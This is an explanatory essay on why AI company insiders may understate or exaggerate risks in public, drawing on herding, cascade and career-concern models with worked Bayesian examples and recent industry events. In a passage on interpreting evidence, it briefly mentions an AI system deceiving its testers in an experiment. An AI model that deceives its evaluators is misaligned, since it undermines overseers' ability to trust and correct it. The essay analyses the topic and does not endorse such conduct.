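# Why AI company leaders and researchers may understate risks and doubts in public

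## What counts as understating a risk or a doubt?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. People in the field call them frontier AI companies, or labs. Their staff see test results, failures and unreleased models that outsiders don't. Thirteen current and former employees wrote in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies possess "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. They added that the companies had weak duties to share some of this information with governments and no duty to share any of it with civil society.

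Outsiders therefore rely on what insiders choose to say, which may be influenced by insiders' salaries, shares, colleagues and causes. The issue drew wide public attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with part of the warning. Nolan reported these events in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). Other insiders may hold similar views and keep quiet, or they may not hold them at all. Some may even express stronger views than they hold.

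### Belief, statement and gap

A person's private belief is what they would say if the answer could not affect their job, money, standing or policy, and their public statement is what they say when it might. A speaker who understates a risk leaves listeners with a lower estimate of it than the speaker's own. The economist Timur Kuran makes the same distinction between private and public for preferences. In his terms, set out in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a private preference is what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures", and preference falsification is choosing a different one to express in public.

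The definition compares a statement with what the speaker believes, not with what is true. A researcher who sincerely puts the chance of disaster at 1% isn't understating the risk by saying so, even if the real chance is far higher. A change of message also doesn't prove that someone's statements differ from their beliefs. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). We can't tell from his words whether he sincerely changed his mind or found the gloomy forecast bad for business.

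A speaker can understate a risk or doubt without saying anything false, by choosing a vague phrase, changing the subject or staying silent. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, reports in its company-by-company review *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek and its leaders do not discuss extreme risks from AI at all. The review also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. Silence under such an order is almost no evidence of what anyone at the company thinks.

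### Timelines, risks and limits

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within a year to eighteen months. Someone who expects AI to reach a given level in two years but says ten is understating the pace of change and the urgency of any danger. Giving a shorter timeline than one believes hides a doubt about progress, and there may be a financial motive for doing so. Angelo (2026), who reported Suleyman's forecast in Fortune, observed that statements like his may help justify the high valuations of some AI companies.

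Statements about risk concern the chance and size of a harm, and they mean little unless they specify a time period and a type of system. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in the same exchange, he stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. Quoting either statement alone gives a listener the wrong idea of his view. People can also interpret the same number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10%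 chance of crashing.

A company can make its current AI systems look stronger than they are by concealing limits on their usefulness. In spring 2026, Uber's chief operating officer said that the cost of AI was getting "harder to justify", a doubt that companies selling AI have good reason not to volunteer. A company can also make its systems look safer than they are by concealing limits on how well it can control them. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote after Coxon's resignation that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, and only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

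Most of the catastrophes that worry people like Hubinger would require AI much more capable than today's, so for many people, doubt about progress is also a reason to be less afraid. An executive who hides that doubt exaggerates the danger along with the product. An accusation that AI companies "understate" is therefore unclear unless the accuser specifies whether they understate the pace of progress, the harm, or the shortcomings.

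### Who is speaking, and to whom

The head of a frontier company has to impress investors, recruits, customers and regulators, often with the same statement. Investors want to hear that a large market will arrive soon. Recruits want important work, and many also want a responsible employer. Customers want a reliable product. Regulators may restrict that product if they hear too much alarm. The occasion also matters. Altman made his cheerful remarks about jobs to the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In the same week, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an AI ethics conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale.

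An employed researcher answers first to managers and colleagues, then to future employers, several of which are likely to be rival labs. Marks was careful to say that he was writing in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Anthropic. That disclaimer protects the company, and perhaps the writer, but readers can still treat the post as news about Anthropic.

The company itself speaks through blog posts, safety reports, replies to journalists and legal filings. The nearest thing it has to a private belief is what its senior people would say if their words had no consequences. They may not agree with the rest of the staff. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The company's publications can also differ from what its leaders say in person. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mentioned extreme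 risks, though its leaders often did.

Legal filings put the company under a different pressure, because investors can sue over dangers that it left out. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages covered threats to the business. In those pages Anthropic acknowledged concern "within our organization" about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and admitted that it might become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. The disclosure looks candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company and played the danger down "quite a lot". Both readings can be right, since a company can disclose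 a danger and still give it less weight than its own people do.

### What listeners lose

The consensus is the average or most common public view at the time a person speaks. A prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence, and a signal is a piece of imperfect private evidence about the truth. Bayes' rule gives the belief that someone should hold after combining the prior with the signal. The simplest model, used in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), has two possible states of the world that are equally likely at the start, and each person gets a signal that is right with probability *p*. One signal in favour of a state raises its probability from one half to *p*, and two opposite signals cancel out.

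The same arithmetic works from any starting point. Suppose everyone in a field puts the chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous at 10%. A researcher runs an internal test that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 80 of those set off the alarm. The other 900 are safe, and 180 of those set it off. So 80 of the 260 alarms come from dangerous models, and a researcher who sees an alarm should move from 10% to about 31%. If the test raises no alarm, the estimate should fall to about 3%, because only 20 of the 740 models that don't set it off are dangerous.

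If the researcher says "10%" in public whatever the test showed, that understates the risk after an alarm and overstates it after a quiet test. Listeners learn nothing about the result because they hear the same number either way. More information is lost when more people do this. If two researchers run independent tests of this quality and both see an alarm, the combined evidence justifies an estimate of 64%. But if both repeat the consensus, the public's estimate stays at 10%, and each researcher thinks the other's estimate is 10% too.

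### Five explanations of an apparent gap

Economists have developed one explanation, concern for reputation, more fully than any other. In their model of reputational herding, a well-informed person repeats the consensus despite their own contrary evidence because agreeing makes them look competent. Under other conditions, the same concern can lead a speaker to depart from the consensus.

Contracts and law can keep people quiet even when they don't care about their reputation. The signers of the 2024 letter wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They thought ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much, because these cover illegal acts and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

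A company may also deliberately slant its message for commercial or political gain. Angelo reported that in April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric about AI. A company can also benefit from raising alarm. When Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%, many observers thought it was a public relations blunder, and others thought it was fear marketing a few weeks before a share sale. The suspicion of strategy is hard to dispel because people can apply it to both warnings and reassurances.

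People who deceive themselves about a risk are sincere when they speak, and the fault is in how they formed their belief. In *Groupthink*, the economist Bénabou (2013) modelled groups whose members feel hope or dread about the future and can choose how to interpret and recall bad news. In the model, denial is contagious when it harms others. Colleagues who ignore a danger make everyone's prospects worse, which makes the truth more painful and gives each member more reason to avoid it. When one person's denial benefits the others, they have less reason to join in. A lab whose staff would all suffer from a shared mistake resembles the contagious case, though Bénabou was not writing about AI. Staff in denial at such a lab would not meet the strict definition of understatement, because they would be saying what they believe. Anonymity and legal protection would not help, because the beliefs themselves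 would be out of line with the evidence.

Lastly, there may be no gap between what people say and what they believe, because people who see no danger are more likely to join and stay. Some low estimates are certainly sincere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. But some worried people stay too. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who understood the risks well and stayed because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

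Several of these can apply to the same person. A researcher might join a company because the danger seems remote, come to doubt that it is, and then find it hard to say so because of a contract and a large shareholding.

### Vesting and unsold shares

Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees come to own gradually under a vesting schedule. Under the usual start-up terms, a new employee owns none of the promised shares for a year and then receives the first quarter of the grant. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes this arrangement as a long-standing tool for keeping staff. If a quarter of a $4 million grant vests after twelve months and the rest vests in equal monthly parts over the next three years, someone who leaves or loses the job after eighteen months keeps $1.5 million and forfeits $2.5 million.

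In April 2025, OpenAI cut the time new employees had to wait for their first shares from twelve months to six, and in December it told staff it was abolishing the wait, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any shares. OpenAI presumably had bold work in mind, but the same reasoning applies to public criticism of the company. Under a six-month wait, new employees have a reason to keep quiet until their first shares arrive, because they would receive none if they left or were dismissed earlier.

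Even people who own shares in a private company usually cannot sell them until the company arranges a sale or lists publicly, because there is no open market for the shares. Until then, their wealth depends on the company's reputation and, to some extent, its goodwill toward them. One demand in the 2024 letter was that companies not punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The sums grew very large in 2026, when Anthropic was preparing a listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion.

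Shares in an AI company give their holder a financial reason to stay quiet about risks if warnings frighten off customers and investors, but a reason to raise alarm if warnings advertise the power of the product. Coxon evidently thought people might suspect him of the second motive when he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He did still hold shares in OpenAI.

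### Why the gap is hard to measure

Nobody can observe a private belief, so researchers compare what people say in public with a stand-in for what they believe, such as their answers to a confidential survey. But survey answers vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to candour.

AI researchers' forecasts can change greatly with how a question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The survey asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Although the two events are nearly identical, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Even for the question about tasks alone, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named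 a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

Questions about extinction had a similar flaw. When asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of power, the median respondent said 5%. Another group was asked for the chance of the same outcome arising from a human failure to control AI, and its median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. AI has advanced a lot since these forecasts were made in 2023, but the wording of a question can still change the answer. If a lab scientist says 2060 on a stage and 2047 on a questionnaire, the gap may look dishonest but could come entirely from how the question was phrased. A fair comparison needs the same people, the same wording and nearly the same date. The date matters because the forecast for tasks moved by thirteen years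 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Whether people sign their names is no easier to interpret. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it (Fortune, 2026). Of the 1,134 signatories on the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved, 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though some of their own bosses had endorsed the statement. Fear of their employers may explain some of this, but so may a dislike of publicity or worry about future employers.

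Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and they were drawn from people who had published at leading conferences, a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of people can matter. The audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the same survey, and their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers.

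## Why would a well-informed person repeat the consensus?

It is hard to tell from surveys whether insiders hold back what they believe, but economic theory can show when they would have a reason to. Audiences can't see a person's competence directly, so they infer it from what that person says, what others say and, sometimes, what turns out to be true. If able people tend to agree with one another, disagreeing looks like a sign of incompetence.

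### Holmström's model of career concerns

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the basic model of career concerns in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which began as a 1982 paper. An employer sees a worker's results but not the talent, effort and luck that produced them. At the start, not even the worker knows how talented they are. Future wages depend on the employer's estimate of that talent, and good results raise the estimate, so the worker makes an effort even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge talent, so it doesn't mislead them, but a worker who slacked off would look less talented.

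A good or bad result affects a person's reputation most early on, when the employer has few others to judge by. If talent and luck vary equally, the employer should attribute half of any surprise in the first year to talent. In the tenth year, with nine earlier results to go on, a surprise should change the employer's estimate of talent by only an eleventh of its size.

Holmström found that career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how well the worker's interest in a reputation matches the firm's interest in profit. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the model without qualitatively changing the results.

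An adviser's statements are often cheap talk, meaning that the adviser gives up nothing by making them and the listener can't verify them. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) describes the usual set-up as one where the expert has "soft information", which they can't prove. A good deal of evidence about AI would be hard, or verifiable, if the people who hold it could publish it. But a researcher who has seen an alarming test result and must keep it confidential can only say "I'm worried", which is cheap talk even though a measurement supports it.

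### Scharfstein and Stein's two forecasters

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who decide one after another whether to invest. It shows that a manager who cares about their career may rationally copy an earlier decision and ignore substantial private information, even though this is wasteful for society. The same reasoning applies to forecasts.

Suppose an audience asks two forecasters, Ann and then Bob, whether some quantity will be high or low. Each forecaster is either able or poor, and neither knows which they are. An able forecaster's private evidence is informative, while a poor forecaster's is noise. If both are able, they see the same evidence, including anything misleading in it, whereas poor forecasters make mistakes independently. Bob hears Ann's answer before giving his own. The audience later learns the truth, compares it with both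 answers, and revises its opinion of each forecaster. Ann and Bob care only about that opinion.

In a numerical example, half of all forecasters are able and half are poor. Able forecasters' evidence is right 80% of the time, poor forecasters' evidence is right 50% of the time, and high and low are equally likely at the start. (The figures that follow are original calculations with Bayes' rule and don't come from the papers.) A speaker's reputation is the probability the audience assigns to the speaker being able, so everyone starts at 0.50.

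Ann sees evidence for "high". The average forecaster is right 65% of the time, so she puts the chance of "high" at 65%. If the audience believes she is reporting her evidence honestly, being right will raise her reputation to 0.40/0.65, or 0.62, and being wrong will lower it to 0.10/0.35, or 0.29. Her expected reputation is 0.65 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.29, or 0.50, if she says "high" and only 0.40 if she says "low", so she tells the truth.

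Bob's private evidence points to "low". Whether he should say so depends on what the audience will conclude from disagreement and from agreement. The table gives the probability of each pattern of evidence for every pairing of types.

| Types | Evidence differs, truth is high | Evidence differs, truth is low | Both see "high", truth is high | Both see "high", truth is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
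| Ann able, Bob poor | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ann poor, Bob able | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both poor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.65 |

The four pairings are equally likely, so Bob's reputation in each case is the sum of the two entries where he is able, divided by the column total. If he dissents honestly and the truth turns out to be high, he alone was wrong, and his reputation falls to 0.10/0.75, or 0.13. If the truth is low, he alone was right, and it becomes 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. His evidence and Ann's cancel out, so he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and expects a reputation of 0.33.

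Now suppose he says "high" and the audience believes he saw "high". If the truth is high, his reputation is 1.20/1.85, or 0.65. If the truth is low, both forecasters were wrong and his reputation is 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. The average is 0.56.

Bob does better by agreeing with Ann even though his evidence conflicts with hers. Two able forecasters never see different evidence, so the conflict proves that at least one of them is poor. Bob would reveal this to the audience before the truth is known if he dissented honestly, so he agrees to hide it.

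Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, connect the model with John Maynard Keynes's remark that "it is better to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The remark slightly exaggerates Bob's situation in this example, since succeeding alone (0.53) is still better for him than a shared failure (0.46). He mostly fears failing alone, which would leave him with 0.13.

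The calculation so far assumes that the audience takes Bob's forecast at face value. An audience that understands his incentives will expect him to say "high" whatever he saw, so it will learn nothing from that forecast and leave his reputation at 0.50. If it would still read an unexpected "low" as honest, dissent would lower his reputation to 0.33, so he still agrees with Ann. Neither audience learns what Bob saw. He thinks "high" and "low" are equally likely, but a listener who took both forecasts at face value would put "high" at 74%, and one who knew to ignore Bob would stay at the 65% that Ann's evidence supports.

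Shared blame can also end a silence suddenly. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a related model by Raghuram Rajan, in which bankers put off admitting to bad loans. In a downturn even able bankers' loans go bad, so the market is more forgiving of an admission when other banks are making one too. Rajan found that New England banks in the 1990s delayed raising their loss reserves, then raised them together. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two researchers there publicly agreed with part of his warning. They may have found it safer to speak once he had, or they may simply have been responding to the news.

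### Does the evidence have to be shared?

Scharfstein and Stein thought that Bob would have a reason to repeat Ann's answer only if able forecasters' evidence was correlated. If able forecasters draw their evidence independently, disagreeing with Ann is not direct evidence against either forecaster's ability, and her answer matters to Bob only as information about the truth. In the example, he puts "high" at 50% after combining his evidence with hers, so whichever answer he gives, he has an even chance of ending with a reputation of 0.62 or 0.29. His expected reputation is 0.45 either way, so he loses nothing by being honest.

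Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000), showed that this tie is a coincidence. It depends on the assumption that a forecaster's evidence, on its own, reveals nothing about the forecaster's ability. In a symmetrical case like this one, that holds only when the two states are exactly equally likely to begin with. Suppose public opinion starts at 60% for "high". Ann's evidence and Bob's still cancel, so Bob stays at 60%, but agreement now brings him 0.48 and dissent 0.42. Any initial tilt towards "high", however small, makes agreement better for him than dissent.

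They also showed that herding can arise at exactly even odds if some evidence is inconclusive. With the example's figures, their condition implies that Bob's answer carries no information if less than about 40% of results are inconclusive. Shared evidence strengthens the tendency to agree but is not necessary for it.

But Bob hides different things in the two cases. When evidence is independent and the truth comes out, he always gains by naming the answer he thinks more likely. At 60% he sincerely says "high" but hides how close the call was. When able forecasters share their evidence, he may name an answer he thinks is probably wrong. If opinion had started at 40% for "high", Bob would believe "low" after hearing Ann but still say "high".

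Both versions have counterparts in AI. Researchers at different companies read the same published papers and look at the same public trends, so the skilled ones may well be misled in the same way. Evidence from unreleased models is closer to independent, because each company keeps its results to itself.

### When the truth never comes out

Everything above assumes that the audience eventually learns the answer. For many claims about catastrophe, that may not happen during anyone's career. Suppose the evidence is independent, both answers seem equally likely at first, and the audience never learns which is right. It can then judge Bob only by comparing him with Ann, who is right more often than not.

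If the two agree, the chance that Bob is able is 0.1475/0.2725, or 0.54. The numerator is the probability that both see "high" and Bob is able, and the denominator is the probability that both see "high". If they disagree, the same calculation gives 0.1025/0.2275, or 0.45. The two chances are no longer tied, and Bob does better by agreeing, even though opinion started out balanced and the evidence was independent. His private belief no longer affects his choice, because nothing that happens later will earn him credit for having been right.

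These are Bob's expected reputations in several versions of the example. In each, Ann has said "high", Bob has seen "low", and the audience assumes both are reporting honestly.

| Evidence of able forecasters | Does the truth come out? | Bob's own probability of "high" | If he agrees | If he dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Independent | Yes | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
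| Independent | Yes | 60% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Independent | No | 50% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Independent | No | 40% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Shared | No | 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |

In the fifth row, Bob thinks "low" is more likely but still gains by saying "high". When the evidence is independent and the truth is not revealed, he gains by saying "high" as long as his own probability of "high" is above 35%.

*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) reaches a more general result. An expert who cares only about looking well informed can convey nothing if the evaluator never gets outside information about the truth. Even when the truth does come out, the expert can credibly send at most two distinct messages, although the model lets evidence vary continuously in strength and gives the expert an unlimited choice of messages. The expert can credibly convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly.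 If the audience is already nearly certain of the answer, the expert cannot credibly convey any information.

If an audience expects an AI researcher to put the risk of disaster at 5%, a researcher whose evidence supports 60% may convey little more than "higher than you think". Ottaviani and Sørensen found that, in the special case where the evidence gives no information about the expert's ability, an expert facing a trusting audience does best to shade the report towards the middle, so a researcher in that position might say 20%.

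These results depend on an audience that only judges the speaker. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), the judge must also act on the advice, and truth-telling by a real expert is then a robust feature of the equilibrium. A safety researcher may therefore have more reason to be frank when advising a manager on whether to release an AI model than when speaking on a podcast. The game-theoretic model also leaves out ordinary motives. Many people would rather be honest than well thought of, and someone who believes a disaster is coming has a stake in preventing it.

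These models also assume, as Valsecchi points out, that speaker and listener agree about what each piece of evidence would mean if they both saw it. People who argue about AI risk often disagree about this. If an AI system deceives its testers in an experiment, one listener might take that as a warning about future systems and another as a quirk of the set-up. An audience that rejects a researcher's way of interpreting evidence may think less of the researcher for that reason alone, regardless of the order of speaking or anyone's record.

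### Information cascades and shared evidence

People can also converge on a wrong answer even when nobody cares about reputation. In an information cascade, a person's choice stops depending on their own evidence because other people's choices outweigh it. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with three people who choose in turn whether to adopt something. Each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

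Ann adopts because her evidence favors it. Bob sees her adopt and does the same, either because his evidence also favors adopting or because it doesn't, which leaves him evenly balanced, and he decides by coin toss. Carol's evidence is against adopting. But if each person's evidence is right 65% of the time, the two adoptions before hers still leave a 55% chance that adopting is right, so she adopts. Everyone after her is in the same position and adopts whatever their own evidence, so the public never learns what evidence she or they had. If they could all see one another's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right choice.

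Carol does what she thinks best, and she would name the same option if asked in confidence. Similarly, a junior researcher at an AI company may see an alarming result, notice that experienced colleagues are calm, and sincerely conclude that the result was a false alarm. The researcher isn't understating anything, but valuable evidence has been lost.

Letting people answer with a number can break a cascade. Hirshleifer and Teoh explain that cascades need choices that are coarse or bounded, because someone who can pick any point on a continuous scale will always shift a little in response to private evidence. If Carol could say "55%", her listeners could infer that she had seen something bad. Asking for numbers does much less against reputational herding. In *Professional Advice*, the expert can give any number but still ends up sending one of two messages.

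People may also agree without influencing one another. Hirshleifer and Teoh use "clustering" for people who act alike because the same outside fact affected each of them separately. If a new model does surprisingly well and a hundred researchers shorten their timelines in the same month, they may all have read the same results. Hirshleifer and Teoh list punishment of dissenters as a separate cause of conformity. An employee who fears dismissal has a reason to keep quiet even if the boss would privately think the dissent was clever.

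These causes are hard to tell apart using the public record alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2000 comment shows that cascades and reputational herding produce exactly the same behaviour when people have independent evidence of two possible kinds and the payoffs are suitable. A run of identical statements from AI researchers is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. Confidential answers would help more, since people in a cascade or a cluster should say the same thing in private as in public, while people protecting a reputation would sometimes say something different.

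### When dissent costs the most

In these models, dissent hurts the speaker more when they speak late, when the truth will emerge slowly or never, and when they have a weak track record.

**Speaking late.** Honesty was Ann's best choice because nobody had spoken before her. Suppose opinion is evenly balanced at the start, and two forecasters with independent evidence have already said "high" and been taken as honest. A third forecaster whose evidence points to "low" then expects 0.50 from agreeing and 0.40 from dissenting, even if the truth will come out. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding is certain to begin in a long enough line of such speakers. Settled opinion has the same effect as earlier speakers. If the audience in the example starts out more than 65% sure of "high", even Ann, who speaks first, does better to say "high" whatever her evidence.

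Hardly anyone can speak first about whether AI might destroy humanity. Surveys have published median estimates, well-known researchers have given their own, and most audiences already have a view. But the first researcher to test an unreleased model for a dangerous ability can speak first, like Ann, at least until colleagues comment. The theory therefore predicts that researchers will speak more frankly about new findings than about the overall chance of catastrophe.

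The pressure to repeat the consensus pushes people towards whatever their audience already believes, so it won't always lead them to understate risk. A researcher with an alarming result has a reason to tone it down for investors who expect steady progress. At Anthropic, where Samuel Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority, a new employee with a reassuring result may have a reason to sound more worried than the evidence warrants. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite work by Canice Prendergast on subordinates who tell their superiors what the superiors already think. They also describe a partial remedy by Naveen Khanna and Steve Slezak for cascades inside firms. If managers report separately to a superior before they hear one another, no cascade can start, but the superior has to put effort into making sure they don't talk.

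Some claims about AI can be tested quickly. Mustafa Suleyman gave a date for his forecast about white-collar work, and Sam Altman has already had to admit a mistake about office jobs. On such questions, a dissenter can hope to be proved right. But if the truth had only an even chance of coming out during Bob's career, with independent evidence and opinion evenly split, he would get 0.50 by agreeing and 0.45 by dissenting.

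Extinction is the extreme case. Suppose Ann calls a system safe, but Bob has evidence that it will kill everyone. If Bob is right, no employer will be left to reward him. He keeps his career only if the system is safe, and then his reputation is 0.29 if he alone gave a warning and 0.62 if he agreed with Ann. A forecaster who cared only about his career would never give that warning. The incentive to agree is weaker for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10%, since survival doesn't refute that forecast, but it doesn't vindicate it either.

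**A weak track record.** In the version with shared evidence, a speaker whom the audience thinks 90% likely to be able can contradict an ordinary colleague and expect that reputation to fall only from 0.90 to 0.82. When an ordinary speaker contradicts someone with a reputation of 0.90, the ordinary speaker's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.09. A junior researcher who publicly disagrees with a celebrated one is in roughly the second situation.

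A strong record reduces the reputation a speaker loses by dissenting but doesn't eliminate the loss, since the speaker with 0.90 could have kept all of it by agreeing. Private knowledge of one's own ability can remove the pressure to agree. The 2000 comment by Ottaviani and Sørensen gives a formula for how much of this knowledge a speaker needs. With the example's numbers, complete herding breaks down once a promising speaker privately puts their chance of being able above 0.67 if able forecasters share evidence, or above 0.55 if their evidence is independent.

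Few people can have that confidence about AI catastrophe. A researcher may have an excellent record of building models or predicting test scores, but no one has a record of predicting human extinction, and it isn't obvious that the first skill carries over to the second. Evan Hubinger and Marks have spoken openly about the danger, which fits the theory because both have established reputations. But their senior colleagues at Anthropic are worried too, so within the company they may be agreeing with the consensus. Coxon fits the theory less well, because he gave his warning after only four months at the company, though he resigned to do it. A speaker who is privately sure of their own ability may instead be tempted to exaggerate a disagreement so that the audience notices.

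## When does concern for reputation lead to exaggeration instead?

Bob repeats Ann's answer because he doesn't know whether he is able, and because the audience values him just as much if Ann is able too. If he does know, or if the audience values him less when Ann is able, the same wish to look competent can push him away from the consensus. Economists call it anti-herding when someone moves further from the consensus than their evidence warrants in order to stand out. Audiences also judge motives, so a speaker may hide or exaggerate a danger to avoid seeming to have the wrong ones.

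### Showing that one has good information

Suppose most people expect AI to match human workers in 20 years, and two researchers each have private evidence pointing to 10. The one with excellent evidence should forecast, say, 12 years, and the one with weak evidence should forecast 18. An audience that can't check the answer will take a forecast far from the consensus as a sign of good evidence, so the second researcher is tempted to say 12 as well.

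Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates their own information. Later they become too conservative to change the investment when new information arrives, because a big change at that stage would suggest that their earlier decisions were badly informed.

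In AI, the counterparts would be newcomers who revise their timelines sharply after every new model, and veterans who defend the forecasts that made them known. Either group could sound too alarmed or too calm. A newcomer can overreact to a reassuring test as easily as to a frightening one, and a veteran who predicted catastrophe has as much to defend as one who dismissed it. Sam Altman admitted he had been wrong about office jobs, which doesn't fit the pattern of clinging to old positions, but his audience could already see the jobs figures by then.

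The herding model suggested that junior people have the most reason to stay close to the consensus, but Prendergast and Stole predicted that they stray furthest from it. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain the conflict by what people know about their own ability and what their audience eventually learns. Forecasters gain by staying near the consensus when they don't know how good they are and their audience will see the outcome, but those who know their ability well enough gain by exaggerating. If people learn their ability through experience, the young should be cautious and the old bold, the reverse of Prendergast and Stole's prediction.

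The evidence from economic forecasting is mixed. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters in a Business Week survey made more radical and less accurate predictions as they became older and more established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicted that result using a different survey. Business Week printed a profile of its most accurate forecaster, while the second survey keeps its forecasters anonymous, so perhaps older forecasters are bold only when the public can identify them. In the model of company decisions in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with high reputations also follow the herd less.

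### When being right alone pays more

*Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) changes the other assumption by making an expert most valuable when no other expert is able. A company that already employs one good forecaster may not pay much for a second who agrees with the first.

The effect can be calculated for Ann and Bob in the version where able forecasters share their evidence. These original calculations assume that the audience takes both forecasts at face value. Ann has said "high" and Bob has seen "low". If he agrees with her, he can expect a reputation of 0.56, made up of a 0.37 chance that both are able and a 0.19 chance that only he is. If he dissents, he can expect 0.33, but all of it comes from cases where only he is able, because two able forecasters would have seen the same evidence.

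So Bob's choice depends on the ratio of what the market pays a sole able expert to what it pays each of two able experts. If the ratio is below about 2.5, he agrees with Ann even when his own evidence contradicts her. Between about 2.5 and 11, the reward for standing out leads him to report his evidence honestly. Above about 11, he contradicts Ann even when his own evidence supports her.

A staff researcher at a frontier company probably faces a low ratio, because these companies hire many good researchers and pay all of them well. A founder who asks investors for billions on the basis of unusual foresight may face a much higher ratio.

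### Forecasting contests

A contest with one prize creates the same incentive, even when nobody is judging the entrants' ability. Suppose ten people enter, and those who name the correct outcome draw lots for the prize. If nine have chosen an outcome with a 40% chance, the tenth entrant has a 4% chance of winning by joining them, but a 10% chance by choosing an outcome that has a 10% chance and that nobody else has picked.

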